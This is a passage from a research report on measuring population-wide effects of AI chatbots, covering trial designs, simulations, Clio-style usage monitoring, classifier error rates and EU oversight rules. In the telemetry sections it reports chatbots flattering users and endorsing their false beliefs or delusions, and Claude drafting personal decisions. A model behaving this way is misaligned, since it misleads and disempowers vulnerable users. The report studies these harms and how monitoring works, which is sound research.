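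*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) found that extra ads on the online radio service Pandora reduced listening about three times as much in the long term as a month-long experiment would have shown.

The same designs could measure what chatbot users gain or lose over time. For example, researchers could take the assistant away from both groups at the end and test what people can do alone. In a brief experiment of this kind by Grace Liu and colleagues, described in ActuIA, people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. On a final test without AI, those who had used the assistant solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for the others. The others had just practised on 12 problems unaided, so the gap may reflect missed practice more than the loss of an existing skill. A holdout lasting months could distinguish these explanations by testing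 skills that people already had at the start.

Holdouts can also reveal small changes that add up. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a group of users who receive none of the changes, to measure the cumulative effect. Suppose ten updates to a chatbot each raise the share of replies that side with the user by 1 percentage point. An A/B test with 5,000 conversations per version has a standard error of about 1 point, so a test of any one update would usually miss the rise. A comparison with a holdout group still on the original version would clearly show the total rise of 10 points.

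### Trials of chatbot use lasting weeks

Trials of how chatbots affect people's lives have been much shorter than these advertising studies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

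The assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes. The trial had about 327 people for each way of talking to the chatbot. By the formula from the section on small shifts, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's initial scores. The trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. It also could not compare chatbot use with no use, because everyone used a chatbot.

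People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Loneliness may have led them to use it more, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes surveys four months apart that suggest loneliness and chatbot use influence each other. By contrast, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, which followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months, linked asking ChatGPT for advice to loneliness at a single point in time but not over the six months. Neither study randomly assigned people to use chatbots.

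A more direct test is to take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked whether participants were still sending messages to ChatGPT. Work and other practical tasks were the most frequent use for 84% of participants.

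Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations during the trial and 0.16 two weeks after it ended. They also met more people in person. The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, while working time did not change significantly. Some participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The group that gave up AI felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the others only at the later survey, so a study that stopped measuring after two weeks would have missed those differences.

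The evidence is fairly weak. Zhao and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, and a smaller effect that reaches significance in such a trial is likely to be an overestimate. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, although the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may be missing.

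If these results hold up, practical use of AI may reduce social contact even though few people use chatbots for company. When someone stops asking a colleague for help, the colleague loses a conversation too. Zhao and colleagues measured only the participants, who gave up AI while most people around them presumably kept using it, so the effect could be quite different if everyone used AI.

A longer trial tested a different kind of product. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) quotes the summary of a six-week experiment in which 486 students at three American institutions either received a well-being app called Flourish or were put on a waiting list. According to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), 58% of the students who answered an open question about using the app described better well-being, consistent with the trial's numerical results. Flourish's developers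 designed it to improve well-being, so the benefit may not extend to general chatbots. The students on the waiting list also had no comparable activity that might have raised their hopes of feeling better.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered a trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, that addresses a gap in the study by MIT and OpenAI. It assigns people either to have personal conversations with AI every day for 28 days or to continue as usual, and measures how lonely they feel and how much they see other people. Four weeks is still too short to show whether an effect grows, levels off or disappears over several years.

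### The limits of holdouts

A holdout gets less useful as it ages. If 5% of its members stop using the product each month, only 54% remain after a year. Those who leave may also differ between groups. Suppose lonely people are more likely to leave a blunt chatbot than a flattering one. The remaining users of the blunt version will then be less lonely, and the flattering version will appear to cause more loneliness than it does. Surveying everyone originally assigned, including those who left, would avoid this bias if most of them replied.

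The provider also has to keep the old model running for the holdout group. If it finds a safety problem in that model, it must either leave those users exposed or change the version they were meant to stay on.

People in a holdout can also switch to a competitor. Suppose a new kind of chatbot has an effect of d = 0.1 on its users, and 40% of the holdout start using a rival product with the same effect. The measured difference falls to 0.06, and detecting it takes about 4,400 people per group instead of 1,600. A company can't normally stop its customers from using other chatbots. Zhao and colleagues could block rival services because their participants had agreed to it, but about 19% of the two-week group members who completed the final survey had still broken the rules.

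People in a holdout group keep the old version of an AI system but still live among people who have the new one. They read the same AI-assisted posts, compete with the same AI-assisted job applicants and find fewer new answers in public forums. Because these effects reach both groups, even a ten-year holdout would not reveal them. To measure the harm to job seekers, for example, researchers would need to keep a whole job market on the old system.

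## Experiments on whole groups

Researchers can find out what happens when a whole job market or school adopts an AI system by randomly assigning the system to groups instead of individuals.

Much recent discussion of such trials concerns social media. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes a local intervention, in which one teenager quits while her friends carry on, from a global one, in which everyone quits. Most published trials test the local kind. A teenager who quits alone still sees the posts her friends show her and misses plans they make online, and their low moods may affect her. Felton compares her to the only person who stops smoking in a badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers.

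### Assigning whole clusters

A cluster-randomized trial can capture effects that pass between members of a group. It has four steps:

1. Divide the population into clusters, such as schools or towns, whose members mostly affect each other.
2. Choose at random which clusters get the system.
3. Measure the outcome for everyone in each cluster, or for a random sample.
4. Compare the clusters' averages.

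In the first section's example, a system for writing job applications gives each user one more reply a month (b = +1), but full coverage lowers everyone's replies by three (c = −3). The average would be 8 replies in towns where everyone has the system and 10 in towns where nobody does. The trial therefore measures the total effect of −2, while an A/B test would measure +1. The trial cannot separate b from c, because each town contains only users or only non-users.

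The comparison no longer measures the total effect if people in different clusters compete with or influence each other, or if many people ignore their assignment. The second problem occurred in an Indonesian trial by the polling organisation SMRC and Princeton University, described in SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026). The researchers recruited 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals and asked 399 to give up social media for a month by themselves, 701 to do so together with any willing adults in their household, and 402 to carry on as usual.

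SMRC concluded that quitting improved mental health. Felton calls the trial suggestive evidence that people benefit more when others quit too, but notes that only about 33% of the other household members complied. Participants' friends outside the household also stayed online, so the trial was far from measuring what would happen if everyone quit.

Cluster trials need larger samples because people in the same cluster tend to resemble each other. The intracluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters rather than within them. If researchers measure m people in each cluster, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

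1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 10,000 people per cluster and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is about 100. A trial that assigns individuals needs 1,600 people per arm to detect a shift of d = 0.1. A cluster trial needs:

| People measured per cluster | Design effect | People measured per arm | Clusters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1,744 | 175 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 3,184 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 17,584 | 18 |
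| 10,000 | 100.99 | 161,584 | 17 |

Measuring 100 people in each of 32 towns per arm is as informative as measuring 10,000 in each of 17, and much cheaper. Researchers need at least 16 towns per arm however many people they measure, because measuring more people in each town does not average out the differences between towns. To detect a shift of d = 0.01, they need at least 1,600 towns per arm.

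In a cluster trial, everyone in the towns with the system has to get it, including people the researchers never measure. With 32 such towns of 10,000 each, that is 320,000 people, so the trial loses much of the safety of a small pilot.

### Giving clusters different coverage

A two-stage trial can separate b from c. Researchers first assign each cluster a level of coverage at random, then randomly choose which people in the cluster get the system. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out a framework for such trials of vaccines in 2008. It defines four effects, which the job seekers' example illustrates at 50% coverage:

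| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users and non-users in the same clusters | 9.5 − 8.5 = +1 |
| Indirect | Non-users in these clusters and people in clusters without the system | 8.5 − 10 = −1.5 |
| Total | Users in these clusters and people in clusters without the system | 9.5 − 10 = −0.5 |
| Overall | Everyone in these clusters and people in clusters without the system | 9 − 10 = −1 |

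Hudgens and Halloran define the total effect at a given coverage. It equals the first section's total effect, which is −2 here, only at full coverage. The overall effect is then also −2, because everyone is a user.

Researchers can estimate the effect of full coverage without any cluster at 0% or 100%. Suppose they assign towns to 10%, 50% or 90% coverage and find these averages:

| Coverage | Users | Non-users |
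|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 7.3 |

Users get one more reply than non-users at every level of coverage, so b = 1. Non-users get 2.4 fewer replies at 90% coverage than at 10%. Dividing by the change in coverage gives c = −2.4/0.8 = −3, and the total effect is b + c = −2.

The estimate of c is much less certain than the estimate of b because it comes from comparing different towns. Suppose there are 20 towns at each level, and town averages would vary with a standard deviation of 1 reply even at equal coverage. The standard error of c is then about 0.4, and the 95% interval for the total effect runs from about −2.8 to −1.2. This interval is wide, but it excludes the gain of 1 that an A/B test would suggest.

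The towns at 50% coverage let researchers check whether the effect follows a straight line as coverage rises. In the example of the two roads it did not, because warning a quarter of the agents shortened the average trip but warning all of them lengthened it. An effect can also change sharply above the highest coverage in the trial. In the hiring example, most of the harm to applicants came when the last employer adopted the shared tool.

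*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a two-stage experiment on a French programme in which private agencies helped unemployed graduates find work. The researchers randomly assigned 235 local areas to offer the help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. Their main analysis covered 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start.

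After eight months, people offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas where nobody was offered it. The programme therefore left people who were offered it only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than if it had not existed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A standard trial within each area would have found the 2.5-point gain, which was temporary, but missed that much of it came at other job seekers' expense.

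The evidence of harm to others is fairly weak. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and it did not clearly grow with coverage. The trial had little power to detect such growth because only 35% of people with an offer enrolled, according to the research network J-PAL. Eligible graduates also made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising coverage from 25% to 75% of eligible graduates raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by only 9.5 points.

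The losses were larger in weak job markets, as the researchers' economic model had predicted. When jobs are scarce, one applicant's extra effort is more likely to displace another applicant. The losses were also concentrated among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

### Clustering a social network

Researchers have to construct the clusters on a social network, because its users aren't already separated the way residents of different towns are. They map who is connected to whom, then use an algorithm to find clusters with many connections inside them and few to the outside. They randomly assign each cluster to one version of the product and compare outcomes. This method is called graph cluster randomization.

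Suppose the job seekers' formula applies to a network, with the c term now depending on the share of a person's contacts who use the system. If 70% of each person's contacts are in their own cluster and half of the clusters get the system, a typical user has 85% of contacts using it and a typical non-user has 15%. The trial's estimate is then b + 0.7c = −1.1, which has the right sign but is only about half of the true loss of 2.

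With larger clusters, fewer connections would cross cluster boundaries, but researchers would have fewer clusters to compare. They could instead analyse only people whose contacts are nearly all in their own cluster, but such people may be unusual.

A company can check for interference by running an ordinary A/B test alongside the cluster trial. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues developed a test that compares the results of the two designs. In the example, the A/B test would show a gain of 1 and the cluster trial a loss of 1.1. If the difference were larger than chance could plausibly explain, it would be evidence of interference, and the company should not rely on the A/B test.

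### Switching a whole market on and off

In a switchback experiment, everyone in a market uses the same version at any one time. Researchers divide time into periods, choose a version at random for each period, and compare the average outcomes. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use this design because drivers and customers in the same city affect each other.

A switchback measures the total effect only if the effect appears and disappears quickly. Suppose that after each switch, the market moves half of the remaining way to its new level every day. Alternating daily would show only a third of the total effect, and alternating weekly would show 72%. Discarding the first three days of each week would raise this to 94%. Longer periods give the market more time to adjust, but they leave fewer periods to compare, so a holiday or a change in the weather can more easily distort the result.

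This design suits advice about traffic better than harms that build up over years. In the earlier example of a public archive, switching an AI assistant on and off in alternate weeks would cut contributions by a quarter on average, and the archive would eventually lose a quarter of its value. But the archive's value would be almost the same in weeks with the assistant as in weeks without it, so the experiment would show no harm. Switching an assistant off for a week would not restore lost skills or friendships either.

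### The 2020 election experiments

Before the 2020 American election, Meta and outside academics ran several large experiments that assigned individuals rather than groups to different versions of Facebook and Instagram. In one, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), the researchers cut 23,377 Facebook users' exposure to content from like-minded sources by about a third. This change did not reduce users' hostility to the other party or make their views less extreme.

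Another trial removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, but the researchers found no change in polarization or individual political attitudes. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) report removing political ads for six weeks in a study of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effects on political knowledge, polarization or turnout.

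Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that we can infer little from small effects like these about what social media does to a society. One of their objections is interference between users, since even someone with a chronological feed sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and reshared. They point out that social media companies developed network clustering to address this problem, but the academic collaborations relied on assigning individuals.

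They also object that removing a product for a few weeks may not undo what it did over years. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would lose little fluency, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them little. In a later experiment on X, switching people to the algorithmic feed affected their political opinions if they had not used it before, but switching existing users away from it had no detectable effect. Assigning whole groups would not solve this problem if everyone in them had already used the product for years.

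Individual effects can also multiply as they spread. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook experiment in which a message let users share that they had voted and see how many others had. The message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes and another 280,000 through users' friends, for a total nearly six times the direct effect.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that such problems usually make estimates too small, but they accept that estimates can also come out too large. This happened in the French job trial, where comparing individuals within an area made the programme look better than it was.

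The researchers on the election project had already conceded part of this argument. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, quotes them acknowledging that the design "cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning the effects of changing the whole platform. They still thought their results could inform expectations about social media's influence in the last weeks of a major election. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that such limits are fundamental barriers to causal conclusions rather than ordinary caveats.

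How reassuring the small effects are depends on how the suspected harm spreads. If a feed changes its own users' opinions and they then persuade their friends, a direct effect near zero leaves little to spread. But if the feed changes what everyone posts and reads, users in both groups may be affected equally. The trials would then find no difference even if the harm were large, as in the earlier example of slanted AI editing.

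### Asking what people would pay for everyone to quit

Surveys can reveal some collective harms without changing who uses a product. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. They then asked how much students would have to be paid, or would pay, to have everyone deactivate it, including themselves. Real money was at stake, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

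On average, users wanted $59 to quit TikTok on their own but would pay $28 to have everyone quit. For Instagram, the amounts were $47 and $10. In the first section's formula, TikTok's private benefit b is $59 and its total effect b + c is −$28, so c is −$87. The average student gains by using TikTok as long as others do, but would prefer that nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap in the published version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025).

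Researchers could ask the same questions about AI. A student might want $50 to be the only one in the class to give up AI for coursework, but might pay $20 for the whole class to give it up. An A/B test would show that the student values the tool, while the second answer would show the pressure to keep up with classmates.

Such surveys can only measure harms that people notice. Job seekers may realise that AI has flooded employers with applications, but people can't put a price on an unnoticed slant in posts or on a public answer that nobody wrote. Some people may also offer to pay because they dislike a company, not because its product harms them.

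### How far these designs suit AI assistants

Felton suggests that cluster trials could be invaluable for studying widespread access to generative AI. Ezaki and colleagues' 2026 traffic experiment was a small laboratory version of such a trial, with AI agents making up between none and all of each group. Outside a laboratory, the best design depends on how far an effect spreads:

| Possible harm | Where the effect mostly spreads | Suitable design |
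|---|---|---|
| Quarrels last longer when both sides consult a flattering chatbot | Couples or flatmates | Assign both people to the same version |
| Pupils stop helping each other | A school | Assign whole schools |
| Drivers crowd onto the same road | A city | Switch the whole city on and off |
| Job applications lose their value as a signal | A local or online job market | Give markets different coverage |
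| AI editing slants public debate | A social network | Assign clusters of the network |
| AI-generated text degrades later models | Most of the internet | No separate groups to compare |

Effects can cross these boundaries. Pupils in different schools talk online, and an employer may recruit from several towns. Institutions can also respond to AI across a whole country. If universities replace essays with oral exams, the change affects pupils in every school, including those without the AI tutor.

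Researchers can't keep a town free of general-purpose chatbots, because so many people already use them. A company could instead give away subscriptions in randomly chosen towns. Suppose this raised coverage from 57%, the level in the American survey cited in the first section, to 67%. Estimating c as precisely as in the three-level example, where coverage differed by 80 points, would take 64 times as many towns, or 1,280 at each level instead of 20. The trial would also measure only the effect of adding users where most people already had AI, not the effect of moving from no AI to today's use.

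New features are easier to study because nobody has them yet. A developer could release a tool for writing job applications in some regions several months before others, then measure how often users and non-users get replies. It would need to start before rivals released similar tools everywhere. An employer can more easily control which software its branches use, so effects between colleagues are among the most practical to test.

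### Simulated populations

Simulations are a partial substitute where researchers can't separate groups. Researchers commonly give language models descriptions of different people, connect these artificial people in a network or market, and run the same population with and without an AI assistant. This lets them compare zero coverage with full coverage without exposing anyone to harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend simulations for studying collective outcomes and feedback loops, alongside experiments and observations.

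The artificial people in a simulation may behave too much alike. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of one model gave matching answers far more often than people did, so a simulation made of such copies could greatly exaggerate homogenization or herding.

Using AI agents to simulate people can mislead. In the traffic experiment, the tip and warning made AI agents' trips much longer but not people's. A navigation company that used those agents to simulate human drivers would have rejected a harmless feature.

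Simulations based on equations instead of language models avoid this problem but depend heavily on their assumptions. In the earlier example of AI-edited posts, the network could amplify or dampen the slant, depending on how much weight people gave their original opinions. Even with a more detailed simulation, researchers would still need to measure that weight in real people.

Researchers can test a simulation against a cluster trial. For example, they could adjust the simulation to match the French areas at 0% and 25% coverage, then check whether it predicts the results at 75%. A language model's training data may include reports of a published trial, so an unpublished one would be a fairer test. The trial's results also have to be precise enough for researchers to distinguish a good prediction from a bad one, which would be difficult with the French data.

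## Usage data held by AI companies

AI companies automatically collect records of how people use their products, on a scale that no trial can match. These records, called telemetry, include conversations that classifiers have sorted into categories. They are large enough to contain many cases of even a very rare harm, but it is hard to recognise those cases and to tell whether the product caused them.

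### From conversations to counts

Anthropic's staff can't read millions of private conversations, so the company has an AI model do it. The system, called Clio, works in five steps, as described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*:

1. Take a random sample of conversations.
2. Record attributes of each one, such as its language, its length and a short summary of what the user wanted. A model writes the summary.
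3. Convert the summaries into embeddings and group similar ones into clusters.
4. Have a model read examples from each cluster and write a title and description.
5. Arrange the clusters from broad to narrow, so that analysts can browse them and count the conversations in each.

The model leaves personal details out of the summaries and cluster descriptions to protect privacy. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum for keeping a cluster.

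Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to do it every day.

Clusters of similar conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, including some that are invisible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but together the requests showed that someone was running a network of automated accounts to produce spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

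Clio's privacy protections make rare harms harder to find. If 30 people in a sample shared the same dangerous delusion and the minimum cluster size was 50, Clio would discard their cluster. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum size and the final privacy check, so a small number of authorised staff can see patterns that the published results leave out and trace them to individual accounts.

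### Distorted beliefs and decisions in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower a user:

- **Reality distortion:** the user could come to believe something false.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person.
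- **Action distortion:** the user leaves important personal decisions or actions to the AI, for example by sending a break-up message it wrote.

A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each kind of distortion, from "none" to "severe". It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, including the user's vulnerability.

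About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion, a rating a conversation could get if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

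About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people seeking personal advice.

These figures measure potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said the words did not sound like them.

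The conversations also provide some real-world evidence for the spirals that Chandra and colleagues modelled. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, users asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did so, and they built further claims on its answer. Claude invented false information much less often than it endorsed what users already believed.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to others. They gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below-average ratings to those in which they seemed to have acted against their own values. People may notice a message they regret sending more easily than a false belief they still hold.

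Training on such ratings could encourage distortion, but the researchers found little sign that Anthropic's usual training signal did so. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the one that a reward model scored highest. This did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three mental health concerns:

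| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people, as Platformer calculated, and 0.15% was 1.2 million. OpenAI appears not to have published any estimates since October 2025, and it warned that later ones might not be comparable.

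The figures for ChatGPT and Claude are not comparable either, because their definitions differ and because OpenAI counted users and messages, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. A sample of conversations gives more weight to heavy users. If 1% of users have 100 conversations a week and everyone else has five, that 1% accounts for 17% of conversations. A weekly count of users gives each user the same weight, but users with more conversations have more chances to trigger a false alarm.

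### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time when it looks for something rare. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that a condition occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations:

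- 100 have the condition, and the classifier flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 don't have it, and the classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is

sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and π is the true share of conversations with the condition. A company that simply reported the share of flagged conversations would put the condition at 0.109%, about 11 times the true figure.

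If the company knows how often its classifier errs, it can correct the estimate:

π = (share flagged − (1 − c)) / (s − (1 − c))

With the numbers above, this correction gives the right answer of 1 in 10,000. But if the company believes the specificity is 99.89% instead of 99.9%, the corrected estimate falls below zero. People would have to check about 384,000 conversations to measure the false alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points, and the remaining uncertainty would still be as large as the condition's true frequency.

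If people read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and found that 83 were flagged correctly, the company could estimate that its classifier detects between 72 and 109 real cases per million conversations. Finding the cases it misses would be much harder, because only about one in every 100,000 unflagged conversations is a real case. Checking flags also requires people to read some of the most private conversations, which Clio was designed to avoid.

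A second classifier could do some of this checking. With 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity and errors independent of the first classifier's, it would leave 81 real cases and 10 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two classifiers may make the same mistakes, especially if they are versions of the same model.

Classifiers mislabel some conversations in real use. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons as harmful, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged many who claimed authority over Claude, such as those who told it to call them "Master".

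Classification errors matter more for the Claude study than its sample size. A rate of 0.076% in 1.5 million conversations is about 1,140 cases, so chance would change the result by only about 6% either way. But a classifier with a specificity of 99.924% could flag the same number of conversations even if there were no real cases. The detailed clusters make it very unlikely that there were none, but they don't show how many of the flags were correct.

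The classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as a success. If there were five moderate conversations for every severe one, and the classifier rated a tenth of the moderate ones as severe, the count of severe cases could be 50% too high. The initial filter erred in the other direction, removing slightly more than 10% of the conversations that it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

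OpenAI acknowledges the same problem. It compares its task to testing for a rare disease and says it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. Its post does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers. Counting users rather than conversations can make the problem worse. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 10,000, and everyone had ten conversations a week, it would wrongly flag 0.1% of users each week, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania.

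### How a trend can appear without a change in harm

One might hope that a classifier's errors would cancel out when a company compares one month with the next. They do so only if the error rates stay the same. In the example above, a small fall in specificity has a much larger effect on the number of flags than a doubling of real cases:

| Per million conversations | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Change |
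|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | – |
| Real cases double | 180 | 1,000 | 1,180 | +8% |
| Specificity falls to 99.85% | 90 | 1,500 | 1,590 | +46% |
| Real cases halve and specificity falls to 99.85% | 45 | 1,500 | 1,545 | +42% |

In the last row, the company would report a sharp rise in a problem that had become half as common.

Specificity can fall when the company switches to a new classifier, or when people's use of the chatbot changes. If more people start writing crime novels with a chatbot, for example, a classifier that sometimes mistakes fiction for real threats will produce more false alarms. A company could detect such changes by having people check a new random sample of flags every month. It could also run any new classifier on old conversations, if it had kept them.

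Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study trends, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers used the same classifier throughout, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise.

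A change in who gives feedback could make troubling conversations look more common even if their number stays the same. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 950 about ordinary tasks and 50 that are troubling and personal. If a better model makes fewer mistakes, people may have less reason to complain about ordinary tasks. If they rate half as many of those conversations, the 50 troubling ones rise from 5% to 9.5% of all rated conversations.

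The cause of the rise in potential distortion remains unknown. Risky topics became more common in the feedback, but that alone does not explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have been more sudden.

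### What conversations leave out

Usage data are better at measuring what a chatbot does than what happens to people afterwards. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of the company's guidelines in difficult mental health conversations, although the clinicians who helped to judge replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The estimate does not show whether fewer people had a crisis, because a user who recovers and one who goes to hospital may both stop writing.

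Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, because people may not notice the harm or never return to mention it. This is plausible, but the figures are a lower bound only if the classifier misses more cases than it wrongly flags. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user whose beliefs changed slowly over months.

Usage data also leaves out people who don't use the product. When Claude told users what someone else was thinking or whether a partner was "toxic", that person had no chance to reply. The recipient of an AI-written break-up message is missing from the data as well. If both sides in a quarrel consult the same chatbot, the company has both conversations but would have to identify the people involved to link the two.

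Each company also has data only on its own product. In one group of conversations, users who believed they had a special cosmic role cited replies from other AI systems as further proof, but Anthropic could see only the conversations with its own system. If a company makes its chatbot more cautious and some vulnerable users move to a competitor, its data will show an improvement even if those users are no better off. Both Anthropic studies also excluded business customers, so they provide little evidence about AI systems that people use at work.

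The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. Some share of ChatGPT's users would show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week even without ChatGPT. If that share were 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure, ChatGPT would have caused no additional cases. If it were 0.06%, ChatGPT would account for 80,000 additional people a week among 800 million users. If it were 0.08%, ChatGPT would be reducing the number of cases. OpenAI's figure is compatible with all three, and a larger sample or a perfect classifier would not show which is true. Researchers need a comparison with people who have less exposure, which the next section covers.

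Usage data could still supply some of the inputs that the formulas in earlier sections need to predict population-scale harms. A company could measure how similar its users' essays are, how far its model's edits shift the stance of political posts, or how many people receive the same investment advice on the same day. To calculate the effect on a population, researchers would also need to know how many people publish the edited posts or follow the advice, and what users of other products are doing.

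### Monitoring duties under the EU's AI Act

Tamkin and colleagues note that usage data can reveal information about an AI company's customers to its competitors, so companies face pressure to withhold it even when publishing it would be in the public interest.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only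 about 5 to 15 companies.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies that sign the code to keep monitoring a model after release. It suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and supporting outside research on the model's effects, but does not require any particular one. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with fewer safeguards. Evaluators can use that access to test how a model behaves, but it does not show them how millions of people use it.

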